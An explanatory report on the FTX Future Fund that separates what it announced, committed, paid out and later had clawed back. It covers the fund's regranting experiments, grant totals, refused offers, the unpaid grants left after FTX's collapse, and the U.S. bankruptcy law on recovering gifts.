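# The FTX Future Fund: what it planned to give, what it committed, what it paid and what was taken back

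## What the fund was and what it said it would spend

The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaking programme of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It ran from February to November 2022 and aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. People who write about its money use four quantities, often without saying which one they mean. *Planned* money is what the fund announced it intended or would be able to give. *Committed* money is what it counted as awarded to a named recipient, whether or not it had sent any money. *Paid* money is what reached recipients before FTX collapsed. *Recovered* money is what recipients later returned to the bankrupt FTX companies, voluntarily, by settlement or by court order. The same dollar can count towards all four, and confusing them can lead to errors of hundreds of millions of dollars.

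### Who ran it and who paid for it

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019. He and a few friends had set up a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 to buy Bitcoin in the United States and sell it in Japan, where it cost about 10% more. According to FA Magazine's *A 30-Year-Old Crypto Billionaire Wants To Give His Fortune Away*, a profile from spring 2022, Alameda made about $20 million within a few weeks, before the price gap closed.

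Bankman-Fried said he wanted the money so that he could give it away. In 2012, as a physics student at MIT, he had lunch with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who was then helping to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others most, and acts on the result. MacAskill suggested "earning to give", which means taking a very well-paid job and donating much of the pay. Effective altruists at first focused on cheap medical help, such as bed nets against malaria. By 2022 many of them, including Bankman-Fried, had moved towards longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that trillions of people may live in the future, so a project with even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction could do more good than relieving suffering now.

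The Future Fund was the foundation's longtermist programme. The foundation had separate programmes for climate change and global poverty, according to the fund's description of itself in Cypherhunter's *Future Fund*. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund also credited "major contributions" to the foundation from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* lists Ellison as co-CEO of Alameda, Wang as FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Singh as FTX's head of engineering. The same three made up the foundation's board, according to a New York Times report that the Khaleej Times reprinted.

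The fund launched with a team of four. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, had spent many years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker close to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The other three were Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. *Announcing the Future Fund*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Aschenbrenner "a driving force behind this". Avital Balwit joined later, and Longterm Wiki lists Balwit among the five who resigned in November.

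### The wording of 28 February 2022

The fund said it planned "to distribute at least $100M this year", and perhaps far more if it came across enough excellent projects. It said it could "in principle" deploy up to $1B that year.

The fund had a fairly firm plan to spend at least $100 million, but it didn't owe that money to anyone. Spending more depended on finding enough projects that the team thought outstanding. The billion-dollar maximum was less firm than the minimum. The words "in principle" and "be able" describe what the fund thought it could spend if it found those projects, and nobody at the fund wrote that it intended to spend that much.

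Both sentences use the phrase "this year". The fund gave no figure for 2023 or any later year, so neither number was a yearly pledge. "This year" probably means the calendar year, because the announcement also set out the fund's "primary goal for 2022". *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) instead refers to the fund's "first year of operation", and the American Bankruptcy Institute also described a range for the first year. The difference matters little because the fund did not last to the end of either period.

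The Future Fund described itself as making "grants and investments", so its $100 million could include stakes in companies as well as gifts. It did not define "distribute", which can mean awarding money or sending it. Whether the fund met its own minimum may depend on which it meant.

### How the ceiling became a pledge

Some of the press reported this correctly. Blockworks put the $100 million floor in its headline and kept the billion as a possibility. Other outlets dropped or changed words in ways that altered the meaning. CryptoGlobe (2022) reported that the fund "is investing up to $1 billion this year", which presents what the fund could spend as what it was already spending and leaves out the floor. Invezz's *FTX launches the “Future Fund”, pledges up to $1 billion* (2022) uses "pledges" in its headline, and the article describes a $1 billion fund out of which at least $100 million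 would come in 2022. The figures are harmless, but the description wrongly suggests that the fund held a billion dollars. Another headline, which survives as Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund plans to deploy $1B for safer AI*, omitted "up to" altogether.

Coinspeaker's *FTX Future Fund* (2022), published the day after the launch, made the strongest claim, that the foundation had "pledged to donate over $1 billion". The word "over" cannot come from the announcement, which gave a billion as the most the fund could deploy. It may come from the fund's website, which, as quoted by CryptoGlobe, said Bankman-Fried hoped to donate "over a billion dollars" in "the next few years". Coinspeaker seems to have merged this hope about his own giving over several years with the fund's plan for one year.

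ForkLog made the opposite mistake and treated the floor as starting capital, "an initial $100m" that might grow to $1 billion. In November 2022, as the fund was ending, Reynolds (2022) wrote in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that FTX had said it would deploy $1 billion "at a rate of $100 million a year", which would have taken ten years. Both figures were the fund's, but the launch announcement did not contain that schedule.

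At launch, the newsletter Astral Codex Ten wrote that the fund's staff hoped to spend $100 million to $1 billion "per year", in an item preserved on the wiki page *Future Fund*. The "per year" misstates the announcement, though it is close to what Bankman-Fried was saying elsewhere.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, asked Bankman-Fried about this in a podcast interview. The interviewer had seen the foundation's website only in draft, so the conversation dates from around the launch. Bankman-Fried's minimum for that year was the same as the fund's, "upwards of 100 million". He hoped to reach hundreds of millions to billions over the next couple of years, and "billions per year" within five to ten. He said he would be "pretty disappointed" if his giving never reached a billion a year. All of this, he said, depended on how well the company did.

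Bankman-Fried gave different figures in other statements from the same months. He told the reporter who wrote the FA Magazine profile that he had given away $50 million in 2021 and would donate at least a few hundred million in 2022, and up to $1 billion. The 2022 range has the same maximum as the fund's but a higher minimum, and it covers all his donations, including those made outside the Future Fund. Blockworks cited a video interview in which he said he planned to donate $500 million "next year".

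The last planning figures date from the autumn of 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) takes them from *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. Lewis describes Bankman-Fried's top lieutenants spending two evenings in the Bahamas discussing priorities for $300 million of giving in 2022 and as much as $1 billion in 2023. If Lewis has the numbers right, the plan to give a billion had by then been pushed back a year. However, the numbers are second-hand and concern FTX's philanthropy in general. Bankman-Fried stated more than once his ambition to give about a billion dollars a year, and the ambition was real, but it was a forecast about his own future wealth and the Future Fund did not promise it.

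### Why the range was so wide

The tenfold gap between the floor and the ceiling makes more sense given what the fund was looking for. Its staff were "particularly keen" on what they called massively scalable projects, meaning ones that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Ten projects at $100 million each would have reached the ceiling. The fund refused applications for less than $100,000, and it would have needed a thousand grants of that size to reach the floor. The year's total therefore depended on whether a few very large projects appeared, which nobody could know in February.

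The fund set no upper limit on funding requests. In the web version of its announcement, which survives as Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, the staff told applicants that they were "willing to make big bets". Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that he had a list of about six things that could make him want to spend $1 billion within two years, and he thought one of them would probably happen. His example of a project worth $1 billion was a map from human genes to human traits. He was also comfortable giving $100 million to a project that was far from certain to work, so long as the expected benefit was high enough.

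The range was also wide because the fund had not yet settled on how to give the money away. It presented 2022 as a year of experiments, whose main goal was to carry out "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". One was an open call, which ran until 21 March and drew about 1,700 applications. Another gave budgets to regrantors, outside people who recommended grants that the fund's staff would not have come across. The staff also wanted to recruit founders for projects they wished existed, and thought this might become their main work for the year. They intended to continue or expand whatever worked, and expected to turn to methods in which the funder took more of the lead if the decentralised ones failed.

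### What stood behind the plan

Large foundations usually hold an endowment, a stock of assets that donors have already handed over and that the foundation spends over many years. The Future Fund announced its spending range "without disclosing its endowment", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Bankman-Fried had not set one up. When a New York Times reporter asked him about this in October 2022, he said it was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was "not liquid enough for it to make sense to do an endowment".

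MacAskill estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in a May 2022 blog post, quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), but warned that crypto assets are hard to value. Estimates of that size relied on venture capitalists' recent valuation of FTX and its American arm at a combined $40 billion, which was not cash he could grant. Wang (2022), in *Giant crypto exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried promises to give away most*, reported his signing of the Giving Pledge in June 2022. Signing did not transfer any money either. The pledge is a public commitment by very rich people to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, with no earlier deadline.

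That left the businesses' income. FTX had promised 1% of its exchange fees to charity, as Fortune (2022) reported, and had no other standing formula for giving. Bankman-Fried put FTX's 2021 revenue at $1.1 billion, 1% of which is $11 million, or about a ninth of the fund's floor. The rest had to come from transfers that the donors chose to make. By his account, FTX earned about $350 million in profit in 2021 and Alameda another $1 billion. On those figures, the floor would have taken about 7% of one year's combined profit and the ceiling about three quarters. The floor therefore looked easy to meet, but reaching the ceiling would have required crypto markets to stay as good as they had been in 2021 and the owners to give up most of what they made. This also assumes that his profit figures were accurate.

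The money also came through several legal entities. When an applicant asked which one would pay, Beckstead answered that the fund might use the non-profit FTX Foundation Inc., a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts), or another entity for an investment in a company. Universities found this awkward. A research administrator at the University of California, Irvine, for example, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status.

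### The collapse

FTX and Alameda were in deep financial trouble well before outsiders knew. According to Cryptonewz's *Notre Dame Professor Reveals FTX’s Financials*, the accounting professor Peter Easton testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that in June 2022 FTX owed its customers $11.3 billion, while FTX and Alameda had $2.3 billion available. That month, the fund reported $132 million in grants and investments to date.

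In early November 2022 CoinDesk, a crypto news site, reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda. He denied it, but a Manhattan jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

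## What the fund committed, and what the published totals count

The fund's staff published one detailed account of their grantmaking, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), in which they counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. They posted it on 1 July 2022, so it covers roughly the fund's first four months. If "distribute" in the launch announcement meant awarding money rather than paying it out, the fund had passed its $100 million minimum by then.

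The $132 million is what the fund committed, and the staff did not report how much of it they had paid. The fund paid some grants in instalments, especially those that ran for several years, so the total could include a grant's full value when the recipient had received only the first payment. Some of the amounts were upper limits, such as up to $490,000 for a summer course on machine learning safety and up to $250,000 for the research group AI Impacts to repeat a survey of AI experts. Another $900,000 was for a blogging prize, which the organisers could pay out only after someone had won.

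Some of the awards were investments rather than gifts. The $10 million for HelixNano, a startup working on a vaccine against all Covid-19 variants, was an investment, although Fortune listed the company among the fund's "notable grant recipients". The $1 million for Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market with play money, was also an investment. The staff did not split the $132 million into gifts and investments, so the total does not show how much the fund meant to give away.

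The total left out about $25 million of awards that the staff thought they were "likely to make soon" but had not yet settled. It also left out everything the FTX Foundation did outside the Future Fund.

Later sources have repeated the $132 million figure as if the fund had already paid it, which the June update does not support. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a news report, wrote that the fund "had spent $132 million" by June 2022, and Longterm Wiki describes the money as "distributed".

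### Regrantors, the open call and the staff's own picks

The staff were most enthusiastic about regranting. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The programme started with 20 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April. The staff checked each regrantor's recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. If they found no problem, they approved the grant, typically within 72 hours. They paid regrantors based on the number and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed the same projects. More than 50 other people, called "grant recommenders", could suggest grants through a short form but had no budget. The staff assigned the two roles partly at random so that they could compare them.

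One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student who had an offer from a law firm. The regrantor recommended funding Leach to work on biosecurity policy instead of joining the firm. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down the offer.

By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 awards worth about $31 million. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for the trial, which was to run until the autumn. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. The unused $70 million or so was only planned, so it does not belong in any total of what the fund committed.

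The staff estimated that about 80% of the regranted money had gone to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring so much to the regrantor. They offered this as a sign that the regrantors weren't wasting money. It also suggests that the regrantors were useful mostly for finding projects, and that they judged projects much as the staff did.

The open call worked more like an ordinary grant round. Anyone could apply during three weeks in March, and the fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, or 4%, for about $27 million. (The same update also gives $26 million, presumably because of rounding.) A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or higher, and the fund accepted 18% of those. That works out at roughly 60 of the 69 awards, so applications with lower scores had almost no chance.

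The results of the open call disappointed the staff, who had hoped to attract startup founders from outside effective altruism. Most of the applications that interested them came from people who already belonged to the movement or worked in the fund's areas. Three weeks may have been too short for an outsider with a full-time job to hear about the fund and work out a proposal. Applicants asked for very large sums, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars, but for projects that would be enormous from the first day, while the staff wanted projects that would start small and could then grow. Reviewing the applications took about twice as long as the staff had hoped. They thought their other work produced more than twice as much value per hour, and had no plans to run another open call in the next few months.

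The staff made the remaining 25 awards, worth about $73 million, on their own initiative, after coming across projects they thought were good. They did not treat these awards as a test of a funding model that could grow very large. They had expected that "the best ones would largely get funded anyway" by somebody else. The fund presented 2022 as a year of experiments, but 55% of the money it had committed by June went to awards outside its two main tests.

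Three awards account for more than half of that $73 million. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, was to receive $15 million to pass on to research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work. The staff called that grant "another experiment with regranting", because an organisation rather than individuals would choose the recipients. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, was to receive about $14 million. The third award was $10 million to HelixNano.

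### Who got the most

The 41 awards of $500,000 or more came to $109 million, or 83% of the total. The 119 awards of less than $50,000 came to only $2 million. Regrantors made 110 of these smaller awards, often to students or people changing careers, and the smallest career grant was $1,450. The average award was about $500,000, but the median was probably not far above $50,000.

The staff also sorted the awards by cause:

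| Area | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Other | 17 | $16 million | 12% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million | 8% |
| Epistemic institutions (forecasting, for example) | 21 | $8 million | 6% |
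| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million | 5% |
| Four smaller areas together | 30 | about $6 million | 5% |

AI received more awards than any other cause, but less money than either biorisk or effective altruism. The average AI award was about $260,000, compared with $1 million for biorisk. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI awards, including one of the largest, $5 million for the organisation Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model.

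AI's 15% share depends on how the staff categorized each award. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety at length, received $2 million. The staff must have filed that award under another category, because the only AI award in the staff-led stream was worth $5 million. A broader definition would give AI a larger share, though nobody seems to have calculated it.

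McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, gives a higher figure for AI safety, about $32 million. McAleese used the fund's grants database to estimate how much went to AI safety between February and August 2022. The estimate counts work on reducing the risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, but not work on matters such as privacy or unemployment. It leaves out grants made after 1 August because McAleese understood that many recipients of later grants had to return the money. McAleese also warned that the figure could be too high if the fund never paid many of the grants. Like the $20 million figure, it is an estimate of committed money, but it covers about six more weeks.

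This $32 million should be compared with a later total than June's, and the nearest one available is from 1 September. Longterm Wiki instead compares it with June's $132 million, treating both as figures for the fund's first four months, which would put the AI share at 24%.

### $160 million or $210 million

As of that date, the fund had awarded over $160 million, according to its website. Fortune reported the figure without breaking it down. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), published on 11 October by the crypto news site ChainCatcher, gave a larger total, made up of over $160 million committed by the fund's staff and over $50 million promised by regrantors. It cited "official information" from the fund for both amounts. The two reports disagree about whether the $160 million includes the regrants.

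June's $132 million included regrants, and adding the $25 million then in preparation gives $157 million, very close to the September figure. If ChainCatcher was right, commitments outside regranting would have had to rise from about $100 million to over $160 million during the summer. The awards in preparation would explain less than half of that increase. The rest would have had to come from new staff-led grants, at a time when the staff had no open call and meant to keep their own grantmaking "in the background".

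This isn't conclusive, since the staff had awarded $73 million on their own initiative in about four months and could have added $60 million in a little over two months by working perhaps 40% faster. ChainCatcher's $50 million is also plausible on its own. Regrantors had awarded $31 million by mid-June, most of it probably after the programme expanded in April, and at that rate they would have passed $50 million before September. But if the $160 million includes that $50 million, everything else grew by only about $10 million over the summer, less than the $25 million the staff had expected to award soon. Some of that $25 million may have been regrants, or may have fallen through.

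The fund's public lists of grants are weak evidence for the lower total. The fund listed grants and regrants on separate web pages, which both went offline after the collapse. In December 2022, Smith (2022) asked where to find them in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, and linked to copies in the Internet Archive. Another user, Marcus Abramovitch, added up the listed grants and got $132,745,920, but did not say whether he had included the regrants page. If he had not, adding the roughly $32 million on that page gives about $165 million, which fits "over $160 million" with regrants included. If he had, the two lists add up to less than even the lower total. Both sums are well below $210 million. However, the staff had described the lists as their *public* grants, and Smith suspected that there were others.

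The $160 million is somewhat more likely than not to include the regrants. It is the better figure to quote for the fund's commitments, with a warning that it may be about $50 million too low. The $210 million comes from one short news item, whose writer may have counted the regrants twice. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for AI safety is about 20% of the lower total and about 15% of the higher one. Both shares are slightly low because the estimate stops a month before the totals do.

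The fund continued working for ten weeks after 1 September but published no later total, so all of these figures exclude anything it committed in those weeks.

### Offers that recipients turned down

The fund's June 2022 total of 262 awards also very probably included at least one that never took effect. In May the fund offered $485,000 to MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, for work on the security risks of biological weapons. In the June update, the staff named this as one of the good biosecurity grants to come out of the open call. MITRE later chose not to go through with it, and a spokesperson told Financial Advisor magazine that MITRE had asked the fund to remove the listing.

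Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on poverty, disease and other global problems, turned down a much larger offer. In July the fund offered it $7.5 million to track changes in living standards, the effects of Covid-19 and other long-term trends. A spokesperson told Financial Advisor that the organisation had been reviewing the offer and carrying out due diligence, and then "decided not to move forward". Neither organisation would say why. In mid-November, after the fund had collapsed, Fortune was still reporting the $7.5 million as a pledge.

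The timing of the July offer suggests that the September total included it, but the fund did not publish a breakdown that would confirm this. Excluding both refused offers reduces the total from $160 million to about $152 million. These are only the refusals that journalists found. Other awards may have been refused without public notice, because the fund's lists did not distinguish between offers, signed agreements and payments.

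### The Anthropic investment

The largest errors come from adding money that was never the Future Fund's. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B round. Anthropic announced that Bankman-Fried had led the round and that Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had also taken part. It did not say how much each invested.

The usual figure for the FTX side's investment in Anthropic is $500 million, which is fairly well supported. A balance sheet that FTX drew up in its last days listed Anthropic at that amount. The figure also fits within the $580 million round, of which it would be 86%. The balance sheet does not show how the $500 million divides between Bankman-Fried, his companies and his colleagues.

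None of this money can be in the Future Fund's totals. In June the fund reported a total of $20 million in AI awards, and the Anthropic investment alone was nearly four times as large as all the fund's commitments across every cause. The investment also bought shares, which the buyers could hope to sell at a profit. Two of the people behind it, Ellison and Singh, sat on the FTX Foundation's board, which may be why writers so often confuse the investment with the fund's grants.

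The New York Times gave a combined total in *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022). According to its standfirst, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues "spent more than $530 million" on fighting the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, more carefully describes the money as "given or promised" to over 70 AI-related organisations. It divides the sum into $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. The $30 million is close to McAleese's estimate. The Future Fund therefore accounts for about 6% of the $530 million. That share was money committed, and the recipients may never have received some of it.

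## How much money reached the recipients

Much of the money the fund committed had not reached the recipients when FTX collapsed, partly because the fund sent some longer grants in instalments. Another of Bankman-Fried's charities, Building a Stronger Future, also paid a large grant in instalments. It promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. By November 2022 it had sent a third of the money, and ProPublica was expecting the rest in April 2023 and April 2024, Fortune reported.

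Paperwork could delay other payments, for example while a university tried to find out which FTX entity would send the money. Some promises depended on an event that had not happened yet, such as somebody winning a prize. Money that reached an intermediary counts as paid even if it went no further. For example, Longview was supposed to pass on its $15 million, so the people expecting a share might not be paid even if Longview had received the whole sum.

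### The resignation letter

The fund's five staff members resigned on 10 November 2022. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer "process grants" and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund. They thought there were likely "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but did not say how many or how much money was involved.

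Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) dates the Future Fund team's resignation to 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. But Fortune (2022) reported on the morning of the 11th that the team had resigned on Thursday, 10 November.

### What the fund left unpaid

The best estimate is that about $90 million of the grants the fund had promised would never be paid. It comes from one anonymous person familiar with the matter, cited in a Bloomberg News story that Financial Advisor magazine reprinted.

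Bloomberg's source seems to have had inside knowledge of the fund. The source said that the public list of grants was incomplete because the fund updated it quarterly and the next update was due, and that millions of dollars had come from an FTX subsidiary that was by then bankrupt. One recipient separately described a payment of that kind. But nobody has published a document that confirms the $90 million, and any error in that figure would make estimates of payments based on it wrong by the same amount.

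Bloomberg also tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, but many did not reply or declined to be interviewed. The bankruptcy later revealed what a few large recipients had received, among them Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety. Without a full count, the only way to estimate the total paid is to subtract the unpaid grants from the committed ones. The answer depends on which committed total one uses:

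| Total committed | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million, the fund's total on 1 September | $90 million | $70 million |
| $152 million, the same total without the two refused offers | $90 million | $62 million |
| $188 million, if the fund kept up its summer pace until November | $90 million | $98 million |
| $210 million, ChainCatcher's total | $90 million | $120 million |

The simplest estimate of what the fund paid, $70 million, comes from subtracting figures with different dates. The $160 million is the total committed by 1 September, while the $90 million is what Bloomberg's source said the fund still owed after the collapse. The fund kept working for ten weeks after 1 September. If the $90 million includes promises from those weeks, the committed total should include them too, which would raise the estimate of payments by the same amount. Commitments grew by about $28 million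 in the ten weeks or so before 1 September. If they grew by that much again, the estimate would be $98 million.

The $70 million estimate may be too high, because the $160 million may still include about $8 million in offers that Our World in Data and MITRE turned down. If Bloomberg's source did not count those offers as unpaid grants, the fund paid about $62 million. If the source did count them, the estimate remains $70 million.

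In October 2022, a month before the collapse, The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk’s Number* reported that the FTX Foundation had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. Bloomberg's $90 million is a separate figure, for money still owed. The New York Times figure can't be an up-to-date total of commitments, because the fund had already awarded over $160 million, so it is either a count of payments or a count of commitments from before June. After the collapse, The New York Times wrote, in the article that the Khaleej Times reprinted, that it was unclear how much had reached recipients and how much was for later instalments.

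If the fund had paid $90 million and still owed $90 million, it had committed about $180 million. At its summer pace, it would have committed close to that much by November. This is weak evidence that the two figures are right, but because they are identical, somebody could also have mixed them up.

Recipients therefore probably received between $70 million and $100 million. An estimate as high as $120 million depends on ChainCatcher's total, which may count the regrants twice.

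The fund committed more than its $100 million minimum for 2022 but probably paid out less than that. It closed seven weeks before the end of the year, and might have reached the minimum in payments by December 31 if FTX had survived.

### Two opposite mistakes

Like the American Bankruptcy Institute, PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* mistakenly treats the fund's commitments as money spent. It cites the same Reuters article and uses the June total of $132 million, but the fund probably hadn't paid out that much even by November.

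Longterm Wiki makes the opposite mistake in a summary that describes approximately $160 million in committed grants "that were not disbursed", which would mean that the recipients got almost nothing. The summary also contradicts the wiki's claim that the fund distributed $132 million. Both could be true only if the fund had committed about $292 million, far more than even ChainCatcher reported.

In November 2022, Gamboa (2022) reported for the Associated Press that the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had donated $190 million. That total covers several organisations and all their causes, and "donated" may include money they had not yet sent, so the figure doesn't show how much the Future Fund paid out.

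### Two recipients

1Day Sooner, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and fair access to vaccines, had received both of its grants. A spokesperson, Jake Eberts, told Bloomberg News that the first, $25,000, arrived in May and that the organisation had spent it. The second, $350,000, arrived in August. 1Day Sooner had spent none of it by the time of the collapse, and had no immediate plans to spend it while the situation was uncertain.

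The $25,000 grant came by wire from North Dimension Inc., one of the more than 130 companies in the FTX bankruptcy. FTX customers had sent deposits to North Dimension, according to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Even a recipient that had been paid in full might not know whether it could keep the money.

Reuters reported that Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student working on the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge, had to drop out when his funding from FTX fell through. He did not realise at first that FTX's collapse would affect him.

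According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Reuters found announcements of Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at top universities, and of more than $13 million in total for university-linked research. It's unclear how much of the $13 million the fund had paid.

### The AI forecasting prize

On 23 September 2022 the fund opened a competition for writing that would change its mind about the future of AI. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million, with a deadline of 23 December.

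The largest prizes were for analyses that moved Beckstead's own probabilities to set levels. He gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could cheaply replace human workers in any job, would exist by 2043. An analysis that moved this to 10% or 45% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. He also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and as a result go extinct or lose most of its potential. Moving that to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Lowering his probability of AGI by 2100 from 60% to 30% would win a further $500,000.

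Entrants could also win $200,000 for work that became the standard reference on one of these questions, or the standard critique of the fund's position. Because the fund was judging challenges to its own beliefs, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly passed over an entry, it could recommend an extra prize. The fund promised to award at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, a total of $195,000, even if nobody changed Beckstead's mind. If entrants had won both $1.5 million prizes, the competition would have cost over $3 million.

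The fund collapsed six weeks before the prize deadline. Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity saying it was "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out". The $90 million should not include the prize money, because the fund had not chosen any winners and so had not committed the money to anyone. People who had spent weeks on their entries still lost the chance to win.

Beckstead suggested that people who had worked on entries for the fund's contest save them for one that Open Philanthropy was planning. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its contest as the "spiritual successor" to the fund's. It planned to divide $225,000 among six entries, less than half of one of the fund's $500,000 prizes. The contest drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

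### What other funders offered

Within days, the effective altruist organisation Nonlinear invited Future Fund grantees to apply for less than $10,000 each to tide them over. The money came from the personal funds of its staff and other donors. Nonlinear had a small budget, and later closed applications and referred people to larger funders.

One of those was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn doubled the budgets for its rapid grants in response to the collapse. According to a comment on the forum post *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, this brought forward money from SFF's next round of grants and did not add to its main budget. Only charities and projects hosted by charities could receive the money, so it was little use to most individuals. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* gives a combined rapid-grant budget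 of about $4 million but does not make clear whether this is before or after the doubling.

Open Philanthropy could offer much more, but Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its own available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist funding, and when it resumed in January 2023 it set a higher standard for grants.

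Open Philanthropy made an exception to the pause for the fund's grantees. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, its staff invited applications from people who had never received some or all of their money, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. The work had to concern biosecurity, AI risk or the longtermist part of effective altruism. The staff warned that they might reject "a sizeable fraction" of the applications. Asked whether they would insure grantees against having to return money, they said they did not expect to.

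Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. It lists its grants to affected organisations separately and gives no total for the programme. Even counting SFF's entire rapid-grant budget, the published amounts come to less than $5 million, compared with the $90 million that the Future Fund left unpaid. Total replacement funding was probably higher, because the figure of less than $5 million excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations.

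## What was taken back, and under what law

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its new managers can sue to recover payments it made beforehand, including payments to charities, and share the money among its creditors. Without these lawsuits, called clawbacks, an owner who saw bankruptcy coming could pay off friends or give away the company's assets. The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under their new chief executive, John Ray) used these powers against recipients of FTX's donations.

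### How an estate can reclaim a gift

The shortest time limit applies to preferences, which are payments that give one creditor more than its fair share just before a bankruptcy. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 58 Avoidance Powers* lists the conditions. The company must have paid a creditor for an existing debt, while insolvent, and within 90 days before the filing (a year if the creditor was an insider). For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. Most grants don't fit this rule, because the recipient of a gift isn't a creditor. The rule could apply to a late instalment of a grant if the fund had signed a binding promise that counted as a debt.

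The more serious threat to grantees was the law on fraudulent transfers, which can apply even if the recipient did nothing fraudulent. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* covers transfers made in the two years before the filing, which included every payment the Future Fund made. The estate can win by showing that the company paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent, under what lawyers call constructive fraud, if the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in financial trouble, for example insolvent on the day it paid. A gift nearly always meets the value condition because the donor gets nothing back. Easton's testimony that FTX and Alameda were billions of dollars short in June 2022 would have helped the estate show insolvency.

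Section 544 lets an estate bring claims that an ordinary unsecured creditor could have brought under state law. Most states have adopted a uniform act that resembles section 548, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, but the lookback period can be longer than two years. A forum commenter who followed the FTX settlements remembered four years as the important threshold. The longer period matters for FTX's donations in 2018 and 2019, before the Future Fund existed.

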